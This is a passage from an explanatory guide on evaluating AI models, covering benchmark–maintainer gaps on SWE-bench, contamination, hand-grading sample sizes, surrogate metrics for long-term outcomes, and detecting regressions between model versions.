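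METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares this grader with the maintainers who decide what enters a project. METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

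The reviewers also judged 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as a measure of noise and divided each model's result by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after that adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 points lower than the automatic scores, compared with 35 points lower without it. The adjustment is imprecise because it is based on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Depending on that rate, the same 34% could be adjusted to anything from 43% to 63%. Maintainers may also have rejected some human patches because the projects' standards have changed since those patches were merged.

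The maintainers rejected patches for poor style, breaking other code, and failing to fix the reported bug. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share that maintainers accepted barely changed because many of the additional passing patches were badly written. GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

METR also found that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. The difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that led the field at their release.

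The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the style problems. All the models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap for late-2026 models is unknown.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create, as a measure of the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The Chinese edition, *為何 SWE-bench Verified 不再衡量頂尖編碼能力* (2026), reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and gives two reasons to distrust the remaining gap.

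First, OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that would reject correct code, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that wrote correct code every time but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%, so the benchmark could measure little improvement beyond 80.9%.

Second, models had trained on some of the problems and their solutions. The two faults can reinforce each other. If a test accepts only code close to the original fix, a model that can reproduce that fix from training has an advantage over one that solves the problem differently.

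Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, partly because maintainers had merged every original fix. But the tests that came with those fixes can still be faulty. In a later audit, OpenAI explained that developers write such tests to check one specific change, so they can reject other valid solutions. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

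OpenAI looked for tests that could reject correct code, while METR checked whether particular rejected patches were good enough to merge. METR found valid patches among the automatic failures for only one of 27 problems, but this does not contradict OpenAI's findings, because a patch can fail a faulty test and still be bad.

### Why the results diverge

Automatic graders usually check what is easy to check. For example, it is easier to test whether a function returns the right number than whether another programmer will understand it. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used exact matching for at least part of the score. Developers who train models against automatic graders improve what the graders can detect, and perhaps little else.

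Contamination, the leak of test items or their answers into the training data, is hard for outsiders to prove, but scores on new items give a clue. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data made by experts, added new items to GDPval, a public benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, and published scores on both the original and the new items.

| Model | Original benchmark | Mercor's extension | Drop in points |
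|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 is last of these five on the original items and first on the extension. The general drop might only reflect harder tasks in Mercor's extension, but that alone wouldn't obviously explain why one model lost 13 points and another 27. The difference could come from contamination or from training on tasks that resemble the original ones. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate.

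That second possibility can occur even if no test items leak. Hong and colleagues compare it to teaching a student to pass a school entrance exam. A model can learn that certain kinds of questions have one short answer, or that the instructions always contain everything it needs, and then do badly when a customer leaves out the order number.

The amount of context a test provides can raise or lower the score. Many benchmarks put all the relevant facts in the prompt, which makes the job easier than real work, where someone has to find them in old emails and meeting notes. A company can also make its own test unfairly hard by leaving out documents that any employee could open.

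Benchmark scores also depend on the tools and settings around a model. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an agent's work on freelance projects with paid professionals' work on the same projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects at the benchmark's launch and on 15.8% with Fable 5. But the newer models also had stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, so the increase isn't due to the models alone.

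Testing models with the same software makes the comparison fair, but the results may not show how the product performs. When OpenAI compared models on computer tasks chosen to provoke mistakes, it used the same generic software throughout and left out protections its customers normally have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did even better with those protections on. A company that wants to know how the product will behave should test it with the settings it will use.

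### Finding the cause for one model

A company can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. For example, version B of the support assistant might score 84% on a public test, but support staff might find only 58% of its answers acceptable in a trial on the company's own questions. The company could then take the steps below.

| Change | Score | What the change suggests |
|---|---|---|
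| Public questions, automatic grader | 84% | |
| New questions of the same kind | 77% | Contamination, or harder questions |
| The same new questions, worded as customers write | 73% | Dependence on the test's format |
| The same answers, graded by support staff | 58% | A grader that misses faults |
| The assistant can also see the customer's order history | 67% | Missing context |

In this example the grader accounts for 15 of the 26 lost points, so the company should stop relying on it before worrying about contamination. Staff should read some answers that the grader failed as well as some it passed, because it may also reject good ones. The company can recover nine points without a new model by supplying order history. A final run with different tools or a longer time limit would test the effect of the settings. The causes can interact, so taking the steps in a different order might give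 somewhat different amounts for each. A four-point change on a few hundred questions may also be noise.

Testing on new questions is the least conclusive step, since they may be harder or easier than the old ones. A comparison group helps, and Epoch AI used one when it tested models on *Slay the Spire*, a nearly decade-old card game that models have learned a lot about, and on a sequel released this year. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, according to Mantell and Stewart. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, which weakens this result as evidence against memorisation. The best human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel.

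Those figures allow a rough correction. The odds of winning are about 3.4 times as high in the sequel for the human players and about 2.6 times as high for Astra. Astra gained slightly less than people did, which is consistent with a small benefit from knowing the old game, but most of its skill evidently carried over. For the support test, staff could answer both sets of questions to provide the same human comparison.

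### How much hand grading is enough

The drawbacks of hand grading are small samples, expensive experts, and disagreement between graders. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* defends subjective grading of realistic tasks partly by pointing out that safety researchers already rate models' risks this way. A more basic defence is that a patch the maintainer won't merge isn't finished work for that project, even if another maintainer might have been more lenient.

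When graders disagree more, a company still needs more questions to detect a difference between two versions, and it can calculate how many. Suppose A's answers are acceptable on 60% of questions and B's on 70%, with only B's answer acceptable on 20% and only A's on 10%. One grader reads both answers to each question without knowing which version wrote them. If graders make independent mistakes, equally often in each direction, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by $\sqrt{\kappa}$. The table shows how many questions the company needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

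| Agreement between two graders | Kappa | Average measured gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 10 points | about 230 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 8.9 points | about 330 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 7.7 points | about 500 |
| 76% | 0.52 | 7.2 points | about 590 |

A sensible target for a choice like this is 90% agreement and about 330 questions. At three minutes an answer, reading both versions' replies would take 33 hours, which is worth the time to avoid replacing a working assistant with a worse one.

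To measure agreement, two people should first grade the same 100 answers. If they agree on 90, the true kappa probably lies between about 0.7 and 0.9. If they agree much less often, the company should look at the disputed answers and clarify the rubric. Taking the majority grade from three people would also help, raising a kappa of 0.52 to about 0.8. But it would take almost 1,000 gradings per version, compared with 590 with one grader per answer, so it makes sense only when suitable questions are scarce. None of this corrects a bias the graders share, such as a liking for long answers.

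A company can also use a small hand-graded sample to correct a large automatic one. Suppose the automatic grader passes 80% of 5,000 answers. Staff check a random 200 and find that, of the 200, it wrongly passed 20% and wrongly failed 2%. The corrected estimate is 62%, with a margin of error of about six points. Hand grading the 200 alone would have given a margin of nearly seven points, so this automatic grader adds very little. If it had wrongly passed only 5% and wrongly failed 1%, the margin would have been 3.5 points.

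These methods suit short answers. For work like Epoch AI's, where one task may take a person days, using 330 tasks is impractical. With fewer tasks, a company can detect only large differences, and it will learn more from the faults that graders describe than from the average score.

As with composite scores, benchmarks may predict usefulness well enough to make evaluating finished work unnecessary when one model is far ahead. OpenAI still says SWE-bench Verified provided a strong signal in the period after its release, and METR explicitly does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models. In Epoch AI's October test, the two models that led on office work also ranked near the top of its index.

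If a benchmark overstated every model's usefulness by 24 points, the most useful model would still score highest. The ranking can be wrong when the overstatement differs between models, as it did with GPT-5's poorly written code. When two models are close on a benchmark, that difference can easily be larger than the gap between their scores, so hand grading is worth the effort mainly for those finalists.

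## Testing whether a proxy metric predicts the outcome that matters

Hand grading can show the support company which version gives better answers, but the grades are still a proxy. Suppose the company ultimately cares about retention, the share of customers who are still customers six months later. It can't wait six months over every release, so it would like to use the satisfaction rating that customers give at the end of a chat. People often confuse three claims about how two such measures are related:

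- Across customers, the more satisfied ones are more likely to stay.
- Across models, versions with higher average satisfaction have had higher retention.
- Across changes, a change that raises satisfaction also raises retention.

Only the claim about changes supports a release decision, because a release is a change. The other two claims can be true even when that one is false. Suppose half of the customers like the company's products. These customers call 90% of their chats satisfactory, and 95% of these customers stay. The other half call 60% of their chats satisfactory, and 75% stay. Satisfaction predicts retention well here, even if the assistant has no effect on who stays. A version with a friendlier tone could raise the ratings to 95% and 70% without increasing retention.

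Ratings and retention may also have risen together across past versions only because the company's products improved. The same problem arises with loss and ability across successive models. Testing whether changes that raise ratings also raise retention requires experiments that assign customers at random and follow them long enough to measure retention.

### The Prentice criterion and the surrogate paradox

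Medical researchers met this problem early. Survival can take years to observe, so cancer trials often measure tumour size instead. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when such a substitute, called a surrogate, is good enough. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write it as

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Here $W$ is the treatment, $Y$ the outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $X$ whatever researchers knew about the person beforehand. The formula means that once $S$ and $X$ are known, $W$ gives no further information about $Y$. For the assistant, it means that among similar, equally satisfied customers, those who got version B are just as likely to stay as those who got version A.

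A change breaks the criterion if it also affects retention by a route that bypasses satisfaction. Suppose each point of satisfaction goes with 2 points of retention. Version B adds 1 point of satisfaction, but it also gives confident wrong answers that customers discover weeks later, and these remove 3 points of retention. The total effect is

$$1 \times 2 - 3 = -1$$

This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a surrogate that is associated with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. From the satisfaction scores alone, the company would have predicted a gain of 2 points.

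A surrogate can fail even when the whole effect passes through it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unmeasured factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, as liking the products did above. Part of the 2 points of retention per point of satisfaction would then come from the kind of customer rather than from satisfaction, and the company would overestimate how much retention it gains by raising satisfaction.

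### The surrogate index

Measuring more than one surrogate can capture some of the effects on the outcome that a single one misses. If version B raises the share of wrong answers by 1.5 points, and each of those points lowers retention by 2 points, then satisfaction and wrong answers together correctly predict a change in retention of 2 − 3 = −1 point.

Athey and colleagues turn this into a general method. They use a historical dataset that contains both the surrogates and the long-term outcome to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the surrogates. They call this prediction a surrogate index, and in a new experiment they compare its average between the two groups. The method assumes that assignment in the experiment is as good as random, that the surrogates meet the Prentice criterion, and that the relation between surrogates and outcome is the same in both datasets. The last assumption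 can fail when the treatment is of a new kind. For example, clicks may predict purchases well for informative adverts but not for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, a trial had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results, fitted an index to data on 13,725 people at three other sites, and checked how soon the index could have predicted the 6.4-point increase.

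| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme had a large effect at first, which then faded, so after six quarters the simple early reading was nearly double the true effect, while the index was within 0.3 points of it. But with only one quarter of data, the index was further off than the early reading, and nobody could have known that six quarters were enough without seeing the nine-year result. If no dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome, researchers can't use the data to test the assumptions. Athey and colleagues therefore hope that researchers will build a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies.

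The method has also worked in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the index's estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from the measured effect on 18-month revenue. A targeting rule trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing practice.

### Learning the relation from past experiments

A company that has run many experiments doesn't have to infer the effect of changes from differences between customers. It can look at what past changes did, in five steps:

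1. Collect past experiments on similar changes that ran long enough to measure retention, including the ones that failed.
2. Estimate each change's effect on satisfaction and its effect on retention.
3. Fit the relation between the two, for example a straight line whose slope is the extra retention per extra point of satisfaction.
4. Correct the slope for noise that the two estimates share.
5. Test the fitted relation on experiments that played no part in the fitting, by checking whether it would have predicted the effect on retention and picked the right version.

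The fourth step is easy to skip. Each experiment estimates satisfaction and retention from the same customers. If chance puts slightly more loyal customers in the group that gets the new version, that group will show higher satisfaction and higher retention, even if the new version has no effect. In another experiment, chance will favour the old version on both measures. A plot of such experiments will show retention rising with satisfaction for reasons unrelated to the changes being tested.

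Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the size of the problem. If an experiment splits $n$ customers evenly between two versions, then on average

$$\text{covariance of estimated effects} = \Lambda + \frac{4}{n}\,\Omega$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the true effects and $\Omega$ is the covariance of the two measures among individual customers. If no change ever had an effect, $\Lambda$ would be zero, and the estimated effects would be as strongly correlated as the measures are among customers.

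The noise can even reverse the sign. Suppose that changes which raise satisfaction tend to lower retention. The true effects on each measure have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.3, so the true slope is −0.3. The noise in each estimate has a variance of 2 and the two noises have a correlation of 0.6, which adds 1.2 to the covariance. The company would then find a slope of

$$\frac{-0.3 + 1.2}{1 + 2} = +0.3$$

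Running more experiments of the same size would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong slope. Ten times as many customers in each experiment would cut the noise variance to a tenth and give a slope of −0.15, which at least has the right sign.

Bibaut and colleagues at Netflix estimate $\Omega$ from user data and subtract the noise term. Another correction randomly splits each experiment's customers into two halves and takes the effect on satisfaction from one half and the effect on retention from the other. The errors are then independent, so they can't create a covariance. Dividing by the covariance between the two halves' satisfaction effects, instead of by the variance, also stops noise from flattening the slope. A team can check whether noise is a problem by randomly reshuffling customers between the treatment and control groups and repeating the analysis. All true effects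 are then zero, so any remaining relation is noise.

At Netflix, Bibaut and colleagues used 96 comparisons to relate a short-term metric to a long-term one. With a million users per experiment, the uncorrected slope was about 50% larger than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise reduced the median bias by about 63%. They measured bias against their own corrected estimate from the full experiments, so the reduction is better evidence that the correction gives consistent answers at different experiment sizes than that those answers are correct.

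### Choosing among several proxies

A proxy that follows the outcome closely may also be so noisy that a normal experiment can't detect a change in it. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two concerns in one measure, which they call proxy quality. It is the correlation between the estimated effect on the proxy and the true effect on the outcome:

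$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise variance}/\text{variance of true effects}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Suppose repeat contacts have a $\rho$ of 0.8 with retention, but their noise variance is eight times the variance of their true effects. Their quality is then 0.8/3, or 0.27. Satisfaction has a $\rho$ of only 0.5, but its noise variance is half the variance of its true effects, so its quality is 0.41 and it is the better proxy. The choice depends on the size of the experiment, because with ten times as many customers, quality rises to 0.60 for repeat contacts but only 0.49 for satisfaction.

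Tripuraneni and colleagues tested the idea on 307 live experiments from an industrial recommendation system. The noise in many candidate proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the outcome, so they used a statistical model to remove the shared noise. They then combined three proxies, with weights that varied with experiment size, and compared this combination with an earlier method on held-out experiments.

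| Metric | Share of experiments with a significant result | Agreement score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Earlier method | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Proxy 1 alone | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Proxy 2 alone | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Proxy 3 alone | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The agreement score is the number of experiments where the proxy and the outcome moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number where they moved in opposite directions, scaled so that the best possible score is 1.

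The combination has the highest agreement and quality, but a quality of 0.30 is low in absolute terms. Under the researchers' assumptions, which include normally distributed effects centred on zero, the proxy would point in the same direction as the true effect on the outcome only about 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% when the proxy moves two standard deviations from zero, so a team using it should be much more willing to act on large gains than on small ones.

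When an experiment is large enough to measure the outcome itself, analysts needn't rely on the proxy alone. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives how to weight the two, giving the proxy more weight when past experiments show that true effects on the proxy track those on the outcome. It also recommends running more, smaller experiments when the proxy is excellent.

### How often an early result reverses

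The simplest proxy is an early reading of the outcome, such as retention after two weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and many elaborate indices predict little better than the early reading, if at all. In Netflix's analysis of 200 experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that this reliability is high enough to favour shorter tests, because the company can then try more ideas.

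The job-training study doesn't necessarily contradict this, because its early reading had the right sign and was wrong only about the size of the effect. The sign is enough if every improvement is worth launching, but the size also matters if the new version costs more to run.

The reassuring evidence also comes from a selected group of experiments. Companies usually stop an experiment early when the change looks bad, so they seldom learn the long-run effects of such changes. Sigerson and colleagues say that public, systematic evidence on how effects develop remains scarce.

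Several of the known reversals came from changes to content quality, which is worrying for a support assistant. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of its quality signals, including those that demoted clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. A two-week test would have led both companies to keep the clickbait. A support assistant's wrong answers could have the same delayed effect.

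### Offline gains and business results at Booking.com

An offline score is one step further from the outcome than a short experiment, because it involves no users. In 2019 Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez of the travel site Booking.com published lessons from about 150 models. They also checked whether better offline scores had led to better business results.

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019) includes a plot in which each point compares a new model with one that a randomised trial had already shown to be valuable. One axis shows the relative gain in an offline score, which was AUC for classifiers and mean reciprocal rank for ranking models. (Reciprocal rank is 1 if the right item comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.) The other axis shows the relative change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book, in a live experiment. The plot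 therefore tests the relationship that matters, which is whether changes in the offline score predict changes in the business metric.

Data Science Central gives the correlation as −0.1. There were 23 comparisons, so the 90% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.45 to 0.27. The data rule out a strong positive relation but not a weak one. Noise could also have made a real relation look weaker, because the two measurements came from different data and their errors would pull the correlation towards zero rather than create a false one. If half the variation in each measurement were noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2, which is inside the interval.

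*150 successful machine learning models* (2019) gives the Booking.com team's four explanations for why a better-performing model may not add value. The old model may already have captured all the available value. The old and new models may agree for most users, so few people see a difference. The new model may be better at winning clicks that don't lead to bookings. Or its predictions may be so accurate that they unsettle people, which the team called an uncanny valley.

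In Motohashi's example, the old model is right in 80% of cases. The new model corrects half of the old one's errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases. Its accuracy rises to 85%, but the two models differ in only 15% of cases. Speed also matters. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, bookings fell by about 0.5%, so a more accurate but slower model could easily lose business.

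Still, Booking.com's projects that introduced machine learning tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects. The comparisons concern later improvements to models that already worked, where there was less left to gain. For these improvements, the team used offline performance as a health check and measured value with randomised trials.

### Coding activity and software releases

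Companies that adopt AI coding tools often count the code their developers write. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who started using AI with similar developers who didn't. Commits (saved changes to the code) rose by 40% with autocomplete tools, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan. Four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

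Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and AI had not sped up these steps as much. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula with that elasticity, if coding $c$ and the remaining human work $h$ have equal weight, output is

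$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}c^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Output is 1 when both inputs are 1. Raising coding by 180%, to 2.8, increases output to 1.24. Even unlimited coding would increase output only to 1.26, because the human work has become the limit.

So commits correctly indicated the direction of the change in releases but greatly overstated its size, and they indicated a gain in total usage that didn't appear. The study matched similar developers rather than assigning AI tools at random, so some of the extra activity may reflect who chose to adopt the tools. That choice seems less likely to explain why the gain shrank at each later stage.

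### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Asking people whether a tool helps them is another common proxy. METR tested it in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Afterwards, Willison reports, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Their answers would have misled a company deciding whether to buy the tool.

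That result concerns the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) started a larger experiment in August 2025 but considers its data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understates the speed-up. METR says in a statement quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* that AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

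Developers' expectations may still indicate where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the new data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. A proxy can help rank tasks even if its estimate of the average effect is wrong.

Speed is itself a proxy for the value of the work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

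### Teams with few past experiments

Few companies have 307 experiments, and fewer have long-running ones. Sigerson and colleagues note that fitting an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long-running experiments as the index has components. A team with five such experiments should fit at most one slope and avoid elaborate weights.

Five experiments can at least show whether the proxy tends to move in the same direction as the outcome. A proxy no better than a coin toss would match the outcome's direction in all five about 3% of the time, and in at least four about 19% of the time. If each experiment measured both effects clearly, five matches are therefore fair evidence that the proxy predicts the direction, but four are only weak evidence.

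Such a team's default is to measure the outcome itself early. This works badly when the outcome is a rare event, like booking a holiday, or when the product is new. The team can also fit an index to ordinary customer data. Two organisations told the workshop that their indexes usually led to the same decisions as the long-term outcome. But when the radio service Pandora compared such methods with a 21-month experiment on advertising, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Such estimates can also look more precise than they are, because the confidence interval leaves out the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

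The most valuable step is to run a few long experiments. The support company could launch version B but keep a random group of customers on version A for six months. If retention is about 90% and far more customers get B, keeping about 7,000 customers on A would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in retention. If B is better, though, those customers go without it for half a year.

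A company can also learn from making its product slightly worse on purpose, as Booking.com did with speed. Bing deliberately degraded its search results and found that users gradually came back less often. The support company could delay replies by a few seconds for a small group and measure the effect on satisfaction and retention. It would learn little about the effect of wrong answers this way, though, and giving customers wrong answers on purpose would be hard to defend.

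### When a validated proxy expires

A relation learned from past experiments holds for changes that work the same way. Most of the workshop's participants thought an index learned from notification experiments could badly mislead a team changing a ranking algorithm. Likewise, the support company should not assume that a slope learned from changes of tone applies to a new language model, which can make new kinds of errors. A very large effect on the proxy is also suspect, because the past experiments may include no effect that large.

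A proxy can stop predicting the outcome because people have started to optimize for it, as happens with reward models. Suppose a company finds that activity after seven days predicts activity after 60. If a team then sends every user a notification on the seventh day, seven-day activity rises for a reason that was absent from the old experiments. Commits may have stopped being a useful proxy even though no one was optimizing for them. When people typed all the code, a commit represented a fairly steady amount of human work, but AI changed that within a few years.

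The mix of users also changes. A short experiment includes mostly people who use the product often, and new customers may respond differently from those in the older data.

A company can check whether a proxy still predicts the outcome by comparing its predictions with later results. Suppose satisfaction scores predicted that version B would raise retention by 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 0.8. Six months later, retention is 0.4 points lower with version B than in a separate group that stayed on version A, with a margin of 0.6. The prediction and the result differ by 1.4 points, which exceeds their combined margin of error of $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.6^2}$, or 1.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The company should stop basing releases on satisfaction until it knows what changed. It would be sensible to repeat the comparison at least once a year, and whenever the company replaces the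 underlying model or begins to train on the proxy.

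## Detecting a new version that scores better and works worse

A proxy that predicted retention well in past experiments can still miss a fault new to this release. The support company therefore needs to check for faults at every stage of a release, starting with stored chats, where mistakes harm nobody.

### Comparing versions case by case

Suppose the company runs versions A and B on the same 1,000 stored chats. A answers 800 correctly and B answers 820, so accuracy rises by two percentage points. But B also gets some chats wrong that A got right.

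| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 770 | 30 |
| A wrong | 50 | 150 |

B fixed 50 chats and broke 30. Researchers call the broken ones negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all cases, which is 3% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 3.75%, so published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds negative flip impact, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. For B it is 30 out of 180, so keeping A would have avoided one in six of B's errors.

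McNemar's test shows whether the two-point gain could be luck. It ignores the 920 chats where both versions were right or both were wrong, because those can't show which version is better. If A and B were equally good, each of the other 80 chats would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $f$ fixed and $b$ broken cases, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{f - b}{\sqrt{f + b}} = \frac{50 - 30}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 2.2$$

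A $z$ above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the gain is probably real. If the company had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 chats, the same scores would have given a $z$ of only about 1.1, because one version might have been given easier chats.

B could also have gained the same two points while breaking many more chats. If it had fixed 120 and broken 100, $z$ would be about 1.3 and the company couldn't rule out luck. If it had fixed 20 and broken none, the gain would still be two points, but $z$ would be 4.5.

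Negative flips can do more harm than a larger number of fixes prevents. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that people learn from experience when to trust a system, so an update should stay compatible with what they have learned. For example, support staff who check the assistant's drafts before customers see them might catch 90% of the mistakes in refund answers, which they read carefully, but only 10% in password answers, which they skim. If all 50 fixes concern refunds, customers are spared only five wrong answers, because staff would have caught the other 45. If all 30 negative flips concern passwords, 27 reach customers. Although B is more accurate than A, customers then get 22 more wrong answers per 1,000 chats until the staff change their habits.

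This argument depends on people having adapted to the old version. When a new customer asks one question and nobody checks the reply, a negative flip does the same harm as any other wrong answer. Negative flips deserve extra weight mainly in products that people use every day or whose output other software relies on.

Negative flips are common in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates above 60% for some combinations of update and task, and finds more flips when the overall gain is small. Its counts for summarisation are high partly because the score is continuous, so even small changes count. Sheng and Lu studied updates between small open models. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while the newer Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The old models solved between 43 and 125 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, and after each update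 the new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old one had solved.

In that study, each model always chose its most likely token, so running it again would give the same answer. Chat assistants usually choose tokens with some randomness, so even two runs of the same version will disagree. If A gets each of 200 difficult chats right 90% of the time, a second run would break about 18 of them and fix about 18 others. The company should run A twice to learn how many flips to expect from chance, then rerun B's apparent flips several times and judge them by the new runs only.

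Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that could predict flips without knowing the right answer. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every task or every update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, warns that an update can also break cases the old model classified with high confidence, so checking only low-confidence cases would miss some flips.

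With a good enough signal, a company could send risky requests back to the old model, as Sheng and Lu demonstrate in a proof of concept. But it would have to keep both models running, and the signals require internal data that closed models don't expose. A company could also train the new version to stay closer to the old one. *MUSCLE* does this by training a small add-on, which cut the negative flip rate by about 40% in one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

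Most companies would probably get more from a list of cases that a new version must not break. But a version that passes every case may fail too often in use. If it passes 300 randomly chosen chats about account security, its true failure rate on such chats could still be as high as 1%, which is far too high if a failure means showing someone else's data.

### Results by user group

Negative flips may mostly affect one kind of customer. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 chats are in Spanish, and B fixes 4 and breaks 22. Accuracy on the Spanish chats falls by 12 points, but accuracy on the other 850 rises by about 4.5, so overall accuracy still rises by two points.

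McNemar's test on the Spanish chats alone gives a $z$ of −3.5. If the company checks ten groups, it should require a $z$ beyond about 2.8 in either direction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%. The Spanish result is well beyond that threshold. In a group with only 20 chats, B would have to break at least eight, even if it fixed none, for the test to detect a change. The company should therefore store extra chats from small groups and give them less weight when it calculates the overall average.

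This method finds problems only in groups that somebody thought to define. If B fails customers who have two accounts, and the company doesn't record who has two accounts, no table by language or region will show the problem, but reading the 30 broken chats one by one might.

### When a reviewer's unease should block a launch

Experts who read both versions' replies side by side can notice faults that no metric measures, but they are slow and can miss rare faults. If 1% of B's replies contain a fault, someone who reads 200 of them has a 13% chance of never seeing it.

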